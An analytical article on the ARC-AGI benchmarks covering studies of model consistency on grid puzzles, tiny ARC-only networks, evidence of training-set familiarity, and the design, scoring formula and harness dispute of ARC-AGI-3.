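They gave five models the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, mostly at low reasoning settings, and ran everything twice.

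| Model | Right output grid | Passed all five other uses | Expected if the five results were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

Much of the large drop from the first column to the second comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. If a model passed each test 85% of the time and the results were independent, it would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than this calculation predicts, because a model that could use a rule in one way could often use it in the others.

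The researchers tested whether asking different questions reveals anything that repeating one question would not, using 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five questions. Asking the five different questions once each produced at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when the same question was asked five times. This small gap almost disappears without the question about making up a new example, with rates of 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures therefore look like general unreliability.

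Beger, Yi and Mitchell put more weight on a test of consistency, which looked at cases where a model had written a correct program but answered another question about the same rule wrongly. The program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time, which they took as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, so a low figure is almost guaranteed. The frequency of such wrong answers is more informative. By the paper's counts, models that had written a correct program still got 16% of the new examples, 10% of the backward questions and 7% of the individual judgements wrong. That is a real weakness, but much milder than the 21% figure makes it seem.

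The researchers also didn't ask people to do the five things, and the average person might fail at least one of them on many tasks too. I think the result counts against the models' reliability but has little bearing on whether they find the rule in the first place.

The study also used 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote and judged to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. The models produced the right grid for 17% to 64% of them but passed all five other uses on only 1% to 8%. The programs were the hardest part, with success rates of 6% to 25%. Across both sets of puzzles, about 85% of the failed programs ran properly but returned a wrong grid, so the usual problem was a wrong rule, not faulty code.

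The models also accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong answers that people gave on the new puzzles. Such errors often come from a nearly correct reading of the rule, and some may fit a different rule that the examples allow.

The new puzzles were harder than the public training tasks, so these scores don't necessarily show that the models only do well on familiar tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's results provide a rough check. It produced the right grid for 64% of the new puzzles, with one try and a low reasoning setting, and it had scored 68.8% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2. If exposure to ARC had produced most of its ARC-AGI-2 score, it should have done much worse on puzzles that no developer had seen.

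### Ten test grids instead of one

Most ARC tasks have a single test grid, so a system gets full credit for a rule that works once. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles around the ConceptARC concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested eight open-weight reasoning models.

The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the tasks, but all ten for only 23%. The following calculation shows how much this depends on small errors:

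```
Right on each grid 63.5% of the time, by chance:   0.635^10 = 0.01
Knows the rule but slips on 5% of grids:           0.95^10  = 0.60
Solved all ten grids in the experiment:                       0.23
```

The model solved all ten grids about twenty times as often as chance would predict. But we can't tell from these figures how many of the remaining tasks it failed because it had the wrong rule, and how many because it made an occasional slip in applying the right one.

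Because of this inconsistency, the share of tasks a system has mastered may be far lower than its average score, though that score is still a fair estimate of how often it gets a grid right. The inconsistency is also evidence against the models' understanding, because a person who has understood a simple rule would rarely apply it correctly to one small grid and wrongly to the next. However, the researchers did not test people or the strongest commercial models on these puzzles.

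The study also contains some of the best evidence that models do form general notions. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the activity inside Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the third example, which gave them a long list of numbers for each task. They then compared tasks in threes, where two needed the same operation, such as moving an object, and the third needed a different one. In the middle layers of the network, the lists for the two matching tasks were closer together 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers compared only tasks whose grids looked similar, the figure was still 72%, whereas measurements of the grids' appearance alone gave 60%.

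The model grouped puzzles partly by what the solver has to do, even when the rules and scenes differed. The researchers have not shown that it uses this grouping to find its answers. They suggest altering the numbers to see whether the answers change.

### Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles

Language models apply a great deal of outside knowledge to ARC. Several researchers have instead trained tiny networks only on ARC-style puzzles.

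Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, a few thousand times fewer than Qwen3.5-27B. It starts with a rough answer and a set of numerical working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then uses them to improve the answer. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The far larger GPT-4.5 scored 10.3% and 0% on the same two tests. A 75-million-parameter network from the IT company Cognizant scored about 76% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set.

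The Tiny Recursive Model builds on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose developers had credited its success to two connected parts that work at different speeds. ARC Prize ran an ablation on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, testing it with pieces removed or replaced. An ordinary network of similar size did nearly as well, so the two-part design added little. Repeatedly revising the answer and training on altered copies of the puzzles mattered much more.

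CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and no prior training. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and spends about 20 minutes on one graphics card searching for the most compact description of that puzzle, which should also determine the missing grid. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC is close to what Chollet asked for in 2019, since it has few priors and practises only on the examples in front of it. Its 20% is about what Wind's hand-built program scored on the private tasks in 2020, so it counts against neither the models nor the test. The Tiny Recursive Model and Cognizant's network are more awkward for ARC Prize. They can only solve grid puzzles, so their scores show that a good result on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't demonstrate general ability. But they also support Chollet's view that a system can solve these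 puzzles without an enormous store of knowledge.

A small network can also need many examples to learn a rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained the Tiny Recursive Model and VARC, an 18-million-parameter network that treats a grid as an image, on the three examples from each of their 1,600 puzzles. They left out the altered copies, the extra training at test time and the voting that such systems normally rely on. The Tiny Recursive Model got 7% of the test grids right and VARC got 18%. With 24 examples per puzzle, VARC's score rose to 77%, and it solved all ten test grids for 58% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models they tested. VARC could learn the rules, but it needed eight times as many examples as a person normally gets. This is a weakness in the network, and it supports ARC as a test, because Chollet designed ARC to expose this kind of inefficiency.

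Ingram and Merritt (2025), in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, trained a network of 1.7 million parameters separately on each of 302 tasks, with 400 examples per task. On 210 of the tasks, it got more than 80% of the cells right but fewer than 10% of the whole grids. They concluded that the network had learned local patterns but could not combine them, and that greater scale would not fix this flaw of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models.

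The high cell counts are weak evidence that the network learned anything about the rules, because copying the input can produce the same counts. Much larger models built on transformers passed 80% on ARC-AGI-2 within three months, which undercuts the claim about scale and limits the finding to small networks.

### The colour code in Gemini's reasoning

Finally, a right answer may come from practice. ARC Prize found a sign of this in November 2025 while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", although ARC Prize's prompt contains only the digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. These pairings are a convention of the software that displays ARC grids.

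*ARC Prize 2025* builds an argument on this:

1. The model recognised the format from the digits and their layout alone, so ARC material must be well represented in its training.
2. The public tasks resemble the hidden ones, because the same designers made both to the same specification.
3. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks that are somewhat different from those they have seen.
4. A company that trains a model on enough public ARC material can therefore raise its score on hidden tasks, even if none of them has leaked.

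The designers call this a new form of overfitting, in which a model fits its training material too closely to do as well on other material. They assert that it is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "accidentally or intentionally", and admit that they can't measure how much it helps.

The colour code is good evidence for the first step, because the model had no other reason to use colours and was unlikely to guess two arbitrary pairings correctly. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on ARC deliberately, because the public tasks, their colours and years of discussion were all on the web. It also doesn't show that any hidden task leaked. Knowing the colours may not have helped either, since a model can recognise a type of puzzle and still have to work out the rule.

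Beger and colleagues tried to measure the effect of familiarity more directly. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as !, ? and &, which leaves every puzzle logically the same, and ran GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation tasks.

| Public evaluation tasks | Digits (two runs) | Symbols (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

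The researchers concluded that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the digits, so its usual scores overestimate how well it handles such puzzles in general. The drop in scores with symbols counts against the models, because a solver that had grasped the rule should do equally well whatever the cells are called. The cause of the drop is less certain, because models also see tables of digits outside ARC, and the software that splits text into tokens may handle a row of punctuation marks badly. A fair test of the researchers' explanation would need a model that had never seen ARC. They call their study preliminary, and the model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks with symbols.

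### Millions of practice puzzles

Developers don't have to stop at the public tasks. MindsAI and NVARC trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles for the contests, and the generator that Mondorf and colleagues built shows how easily a program can make them. It puts together three components:

- a scene, such as a hollow rectangle surrounded by single cells;
- a way of choosing objects, such as everything inside the rectangle;
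- an action, such as turning the chosen objects green.

Choosing the objects above the rectangle instead gives a new puzzle. With 50 of each component there would be 125,000 combinations, though a lot of them would not fit together, and each could appear in many sizes and colours. The program that makes a puzzle also computes its solution, so nobody has to solve it by hand. The researchers checked their puzzles and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

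A company could automate the whole cycle. A language model would write new components, the program would turn them into puzzles with known answers, and the model would attempt the puzzles and train on its successes. Parts of this cycle are already public. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a system by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer that improves a language model by training it on records of its own attempts at ARC puzzles. Nobody outside the large companies knows how much of the cycle they have automated.

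A system may already have met a puzzle's rule in other puzzles, which is a weakness of the test, as Chollet conceded in 2024. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 could compare their tasks with one another, but not with the millions of puzzles on other people's computers. A private set guarantees that a system has not seen a particular puzzle, but not that the rule is new to the system, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires.

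One reply to the designers is that they intended some practice, since the public training tasks exist to teach the basic notions. It is hard to say where learning those notions ends and overfitting begins.

Practice on lookalike tasks has not been enough on its own, since MindsAI's model did badly until it could also train on the examples of each hidden task. Such practice also carried over poorly to ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues compared seven systems on both versions. Land's system had the smallest loss, at 23% of its ARC-AGI-1 score, and MindsAI's had the largest, at 77%. Land's was built on a commercial model with much broader training, which suggests that general ability helped it more than ARC practice. The comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-2 is harder and the two systems had very different budgets.

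The strongest reply is that the designers' own argument depends on the models having some real ability. Its third step requires that a model can solve tasks that differ from its training, and ARC Prize says that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", its term for the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. The dispute is therefore about how much the hidden tasks differ from the practice material, which can't be determined from a score. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) concludes that anyone comparing ARC systems should state how new the tasks were and how much each system adapted, because systems can be equally accurate without being equally good at transfer. For commercial models, only the companies could supply that information. They could also train the same model with and without ARC-like puzzles and compare the results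 on hidden tasks.

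## ARC-AGI-3 and how it counts actions

By the time ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, its designers believed that companies had trained their models, deliberately or not, on so many grid puzzles that the hidden test puzzles were no longer really new to the models. Harder grid puzzles would probably have had the same problem, so the designers instead built 135 small games that come without instructions.

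### Why the designers gave up static puzzles

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can now automate work in any field where the underlying model knows enough and answers can be checked exactly. Answers to grid puzzles could always be checked this way, and training on generated puzzles could supply the knowledge.

The puzzles also leave out much of what people do when they face something unfamiliar. The solver has all the information from the start, and the task is always to fill in the missing grid. The designers wanted ARC-AGI-3 to test four abilities:

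- Exploration. The player has to act to get information.
- Modelling. The player turns observations into an idea of how the game works, good enough to predict what an action will do.
- Goal-setting. The player decides what is worth aiming for, because nobody states the goal.
- Planning and execution. The player chooses a sequence of actions and corrects it when something unexpected happens.

The earlier versions mainly tested modelling. ARC-AGI-3 has a single score for all four abilities, so a low score doesn't show which of them a system lacks.

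### What the player sees

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to sixteen colours. After an action, a short animation sometimes shows an object sliding across the screen. Nothing happens between actions, so the player can stop to think.

The games share a small set of controls. Four keys stand for up, down, left and right, and a fifth does something different in each game, such as rotating or picking something up. Some games also let the player click on a cell or undo the last action. The player can see which controls a game allows, but not which of the 4,096 cells respond to a click.

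A game consists of levels, and finishing one opens the next. The public games have six to ten levels each. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The prompt for an AI model begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise only explains how to reply. ARC Prize gave its human testers the same prompt.

The public game ls20 shows how little a player starts with. Even its name is a code, because the designers keep the games' descriptive names private in case they give something away. Its first level has a five-by-five block, with two rows of one colour above three rows of another. The player doesn't know whether the block is theirs to move, an obstacle or decoration.

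A first attempt might go like this:

1. The player presses the up key and compares the new grid with the old one.
2. If the block has moved, it is probably the player's piece, and the other direction keys probably move it too.
3. Something else on the grid stands out, so the player heads for it to see whether it matters.
4. The player loses a life. The level allows three, so the player works out what went wrong and plans a different route.

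Thirteen people played ls20 in ARC Prize's tests. Six finished all seven levels, two finished five, and the other five finished no more than two. Everyone who got past the third level therefore completed at least five, which suggests that understanding the game is harder than playing it. ARC Prize drew a similar conclusion about another public game, cd82, where most people who got past the second level went on to finish.

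### Keeping out luck and familiarity

The designers required each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the collection. As a practical test, they asked whether a single program could solve two games in half the combined length of two separate programs, or less. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

This test is lenient. If each of two games needs a 100-line program, the pair passes with a joint program of 110 lines, even though the second game adds only ten. The test excludes near-copies but not games that share most of their ideas.

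To check that nobody could win by pressing keys at random, the designers also had software play each game randomly for up to 50,000 steps, and then for up to a million. They had first tried building the games in Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow and wrote their own engine, which runs at 1,000 frames per second or more. At that speed, a million steps takes about a quarter of an hour.

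The software also mapped the levels as networks, in which each point is a game state and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. When two sequences of actions led to the same state, the software merged them. It could then calculate the chance that random play would win the level, or at least put bounds on that chance.

The designers allowed random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. On the first level of ls20, the exact chance is 1 in 355, about 28 times that limit. They accept occasional lucky wins on tutorial levels, so ls20 fits their policy as a whole. But they also write that the 50,000-step test checks that no level can be won by accident, without mentioning an exception for tutorials.

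The argument about overfitting on the grid puzzles depended on the public and hidden tasks being alike. ARC-AGI-2 had more than four public tasks for each hidden one. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, half semi-private and half private. The hidden games share few mechanics with the public games, so practising on the public ones should help less.

The designers released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, to show that scores on those games prove little. By July 2026, ARC Prize's community leaderboard also listed an AI system with a self-reported 100%.

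Developers can still write their own practice games. ARC Prize publishes its game engine and a guide to making games with it, including a complete example that is only a page or two of code. The designers recognise that a system could train on many similar games. Good practice games may be harder to mass-produce than grid puzzles, since the designers often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it.

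### Why the score counts actions

The example game in ARC Prize's guide shows what an action count adds. The grid contains coloured squares, and clicking on a square removes it. A level ends when none are left. The five levels have 1, 4, 9, 16 and 64 squares. A player who has understood this needs 64 clicks for the last level. A program that clicks at random will also finish it eventually, but if the last remaining square is a single cell, hitting it takes 4,096 clicks on average. Both players complete the level, and only the number of clicks tells them apart. (The game would not qualify for ARC-AGI-3, because the designers reject games that repeat one idea on a larger scale.)

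In a 2025 contest that ARC Prize held on preview games, the two leading programs tried as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance.

The designers considered other resources that an efficient learner would save, including time, computing and the risk of losing a life, but they chose to count only actions because people and machines both take them. A model can therefore reason for an hour between two moves, or write a program that simulates the game, without losing any points. This favours machines, because the human testers had about 20 minutes per game. ARC Prize shows the cost of each run separately.

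The action count measures experience, in Chollet's sense, more directly than anything in the first two versions, but it covers only experience gained inside the game, not what a model learned in training.

### The formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). The designers based it on a measure from robotics that rates a robot both on whether it reaches its destination and on how direct its route was. In the version that ARC Prize describes in its documentation, the calculation is:

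```
Level score  S = (h / a)²,  at most 1.15

Game score   E = (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + ... + n×Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
             at most (1 + 2 + ... + k) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)

Total score  T = average of E over all games
```

Here a is the number of actions the system took on the level and h is the human baseline. The system finished k of the game's n levels, and any level it did not finish scores zero.

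The baseline uses only first attempts, because ARC Prize wants to measure learning and not memory. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who finished it from fewest actions to most and takes the upper median, which is third place out of four or five and fourth out of six. Players who got stuck are left out, so the baseline for a late level reflects only those who got through it. On the last level of ls20, it is the fourth-lowest count among 13 players.

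Consider a game with five levels, where the human baselines for the first three are 10, 12 and 20 actions. A system finishes those levels in 10, 24 and 40 actions, then gets stuck:

```
           Human   System   Level score        Weight   Contribution
Level 1     10       10     (10/10)² = 1.00      1          1.00
Level 2     12       24     (12/24)² = 0.25      2          0.50
Level 3     20       40     (20/40)² = 0.25      3          0.75
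Level 4      –        –     0                    4          0
Level 5      –        –     0                    5          0

Game score:  2.25 / 15         = 15%
Cap:         (1 + 2 + 3) / 15  = 40%
```

The cap limits how much a system can score by playing a few levels very efficiently. If the system had beaten the human baseline by a wide margin on all three levels, it would have scored 1.15 on each. The weighted average would then have been 46%, but the cap would have reduced it to 40%.

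ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ in length. In the public game vc33, people need about 50 actions for the sixth level and fewer than five for the first. If ARC Prize compared total actions per game, a small inefficiency on the sixth level would outweigh any result on the first.

Later levels have larger weights because a system can sometimes win the early ones by luck. The published formula assumes five levels, although the designers require at least six in every game. In ls20, which has seven, the first level is worth 3.6% of the game score (1/28) and the last 25%.

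ARC Prize does not explain in its scoring documentation whether the actions a player takes before restarting a level count toward the score. The designers describe the measure as the total number of actions on first exposure, which suggests that these actions count.

### The cut-off at five times the human count

Testing a strong model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. A model that finishes on the last permitted action scores (1/5)², or 4%, which is the lowest possible score for a finished level.

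The designers call the effect on scores negligible, because a slower finish would have earned less than 4% for that level anyway. But a model stopped on one level also loses the chance to play the later ones. Suppose a model needs 60 actions on the first level of a five-level game, where the human baseline is 10, because it tries everything to learn the controls. Even if it would then match the human baseline on the other four levels, it never gets to play them.

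```
Without the cut-off:  (1 × 0.028 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15  = 93.5%
With the cut-off:     stopped on level 1                =  0%
```

This is an extreme case, but exploring heavily at the start is a sensible way to learn a game. The effect is negligible only if systems that are very slow on one level would also do badly on the rest.

### What changed between March and April 2026

ARC Prize added the squaring and the level weights to its software on 9 March 2026, shortly before launch. It changed the scoring again on 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), which lists no later change.

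At launch, the baseline was the second-best human player. ARC Prize left out the best player to exclude freak results while still using a competent player as the standard, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. People and programs then played the public games nearly a million times, and ARC Prize found two problems.

In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution. A lucky player could then set a baseline that an equally good but unlucky player could not match. ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the upper median.

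The other problem was that each level's score was capped at 100%. A player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100% overall, because the other levels could not make up for the bad one. ARC Prize raised the cap to 115%. It kept a cap because a system might find an unintended shortcut, such as finishing a 20-action level in two actions, and that level would otherwise dominate the game score.

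*ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the new limit on level scores. Its text gives a maximum of 115%, but its formula limits h/a to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* supports the 115% figure, stating that a system "can receive at most 1.15" for a level.

The difference matters only for systems that beat the human baseline on some levels. Suppose a system earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. With a limit of 115%, it can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. With a limit of 132%, it can use about 68% more.

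A perfect score is therefore slightly easier to get than ARC Prize suggests, because a system can now make up for a somewhat inefficient level with more efficient ones. ARC Prize wrote in April that a score of 100% means an AI system matched or beat the human baseline on every level of every game, which was true under the launch rules.

ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is tiny for a person but would be a lot for the models of the time, which scored below 1%. The new rule leaves the baseline unchanged if only two or three people finish a level, because the upper median is then the second-fastest of them. This assumes that the old rule also ranked players level by level. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which has the largest weight.

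On the same day, ARC Prize released new versions of 15 public games. Its changelog does not describe the revisions, so public scores from before and after 14 April may not be directly comparable.

### Is the score too harsh?

The system in the worked example finished three levels out of five and scored 15%. Each part of the formula lowered its score:

| Way of scoring the same play | Result |
|---|---|
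| Share of levels finished | 60% |
| Share of levels finished, with later levels weighted more | 40% |
| Weighted levels, with efficiency not squared | 23% |
| RHAE | 15% |
| Whole games finished | 0% |

The last row shows that RHAE is not always the harshest scoring method. ARC Prize's published figure of 42% for people counts only plays in which someone finished the whole game. By that standard, the system would get no credit for its three levels.

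momom2, the forum user who objected to the claim that humans score 100%, also criticised the formula. The user argued that it punishes anything below human performance quadratically "for no reason", gives the most weight to the hardest levels, and so is informative only when a system gets close to human performance.

The designers square the ratio of human actions to system actions because otherwise a system that needed twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit. They thought this too generous to separate near-human play from clearly worse play. Squaring separates strong systems better but makes weak ones harder to tell apart. Cutting actions from twice the human count to one and a half times raises a system's level score from 25% to 44%, while cutting them from five times to four raises it only from 4% to 6%.

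At launch, every model scored at the low end. If every game had seven levels, like ls20, a system that finished only the first level of each game, in twice the human number of actions, would score 0.9%. A score "below 1%" could thus come from a system that can do almost nothing or from one that solves every tutorial. It is fair to give little credit for solving tutorials, since the designers made those levels easy for AI as well as for people, but the number of levels finished would still help readers distinguish between these systems.

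The baseline itself is uncertain, because only about ten people tried most of the games and fewer reached the later levels. Squaring magnifies the error. A system that needs 40 actions on a level scores 25% with a baseline of 20 actions and 36% with a baseline of 24, so a baseline 20% higher raises the level score by 44%. These errors should partly cancel out over 55 games, so they affect the total less than the score on a single game.

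The formula is also harsher on ordinary people than the phrase "humans score 100%" implies. The cap makes it possible to work out the highest average score that the 13 people who played ls20 could have got:

```
6 people finished 7 levels:              at most 100%  each
2 people finished 5 levels:              at most 53.6% each
1 person finished 2 levels:              at most 10.7%
4 people finished 1 level or none:       at most 3.6%  each

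Average:                                 at most about 56%
```

The real average was probably lower, because some testers who finished would have used more actions than the baseline. A model that scored 50% on ls20 could therefore be about as good at it as the average tester.

momom2 also complained that the limits prevent the test from measuring better-than-human performance, which made it "close to a binary metric". That is an exaggeration, because a system that finishes everything at half the human efficiency scores 25%, not zero. But the user was right about the upper limit. Two systems that both score 100% could need very different numbers of actions, and only the raw counts would show it. The designers accept this because they built the test to measure how far AI falls short of people, and they count it as beaten once a system matches human efficiency on games it has never seen.

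## ARC-AGI-3 results and the dispute over test settings

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another. Both tests used the same hidden games and differed only in the harness, the software that shows the model each grid, sends the model's actions to the game and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see.

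### From the preview to GPT-6 Astra

Stochastic Goose, a small neural network that learned during play which actions changed the screen, won the 2025 preview contest with a score of 12.58%. Every language model scored far lower at the full launch in March 2026, but the results aren't on the same scale. The preview had only six games, and ARC Prize didn't add squared efficiency and level weights to the score until that March. Under those rules, a program that wins by trying large numbers of actions loses most of its credit.

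ARC Prize's launch slogan gave leading AI's score as 0.26%, but the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 0.37%. After a change to the scoring rules, *ARC-AGI-3*'s April revision listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%.

The next few models did little better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 1 June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a record score of 1.5%. The large gains came in the following three months, ending with the two Astra results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

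| Date | Model | Semi-private score | Settings and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | Launch scoring |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Revised scoring |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | About $10,000 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Maximum reasoning |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | High reasoning |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Maximum reasoning, Standard harness, $26,098 |
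| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | High reasoning, Provider Adapter harness, $18,817 |

All the scores except the last come from ARC Prize's own harness, which treats every company's model the same way.

ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort because it had little time before the release. Astra scored 54.8% at the same effort and on the same harness, so that is the fairer figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%. The record before Opus 5 is also unclear. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives it as 7.8% but also reports that, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Fable models had reached around 20%.

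Astra's two runs cost about 2 and 2.5 times the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, or roughly $340 and $475 per game over 55 games. The human testers each played about six games, and their attendance fees came to about $19 to $23 per game.

### What a model can see when it chooses a move

A language model keeps nothing between requests, so each time the harness asks for a move, the model can use only what comes with that request. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private chain of reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind them.

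In the public game ls20, which starts with an unexplained five-by-five block, this could go as follows:

1. The model sees the first grid. It thinks of three things the block might be, works out that pressing the up key would tell them apart, and plans what to do in each case.
2. It answers "up", with the note "testing whether the block moves".
3. The harness saves the move and the note and throws away the rest.
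4. The model sees the new grid, in which the block has moved. The plan for this case is gone, so the model has to work out the situation again before it can choose a second move.

The harness also limited how much of the game the model could see. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, which OpenAI calls rolling truncation. If each cell takes one character, the limit works out as follows:

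```
One grid:        64 × 64          = 4,096 characters
Grids that fit:  175,000 / 4,096  = about 42
```

The real number is lower, because notes take up space and some actions produce several grids. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33. A model that matched this would reach the end of the level no longer able to see its start or the tutorial level, even though later levels build on what the tutorial teaches.

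OpenAI changed two settings. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so in step 4 the model would still have its three explanations and its plan. The harness passes on an identifier for the previous response, and OpenAI's servers restore the reasoning, so the harness doesn't need to read it. The second, compaction, replaces the older part of an overlong conversation with a summary. Forty grids might become a few lines about what each key does and which objects make the player lose a life.

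### OpenAI's own run and Chollet's reply

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games in July. It scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% with both settings turned on, while producing about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the settings. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had finished more than the first.

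Many readers compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, as did The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on the semi-private ones, which seem to be harder for models. With ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. This fits the description of the public games in *ARC-AGI-3* better than the one in the testing policy, which calls the public games harder. If the two settings had raised Sol's semi-private score in the same proportion as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5's. Opus 5 might also have done better with similar settings.

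OpenAI also estimated from the official records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Sol therefore scored below that average even with its reasoning retained.

Chollet replied that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed, but that general settings were acceptable if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He said ARC Prize had discussed compaction with OpenAI at length and was glad the company had begun to find the answer. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

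This was a considerable concession, and the case for it is strong. The foundation's policy is to test humans and AI models by the same procedure, but the people it tested could remember what they had tried and why, while the models lost their reasoning after every move. OpenAI also trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained, so ARC Prize had been testing Sol under conditions that differed from its training.

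ARC Prize chose a simple, common harness because it makes a model's shortcomings easier to see and comparisons fairer. If each company supplies its own memory system, a gap between two scores may come from the memory systems rather than the models. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should not need outside help with an unfamiliar task. That is a good reason to exclude software that plays part of the game, but a weak reason to exclude retained reasoning, which only gives a model back its own work.

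Using the same harness for every model may not make a test fair. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface offered. If it had, OpenAI's models were at a disadvantage even with the settings unchanged.

### The two Astra scores

By September, ARC Prize was testing models with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting conversations.

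| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,100 | about $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $40,700 | about $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,300 | about $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,100 | about $17,300 |

More reasoning lowered the cost of the runs. Astra reasoned longer about each move but finished the games in fewer moves, so the harness sent it fewer requests.

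The effort setting made a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, so most of the adapter's benefit must come from its other features, probably compaction, or from ideas the model wrote in its visible messages.

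ARC Prize's cut-off for slow models may also have widened the gap. A model that loses track of a rule and acts aimlessly for too long gets no credit for any later level, so a moderate memory problem could lower its score by many points.

Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

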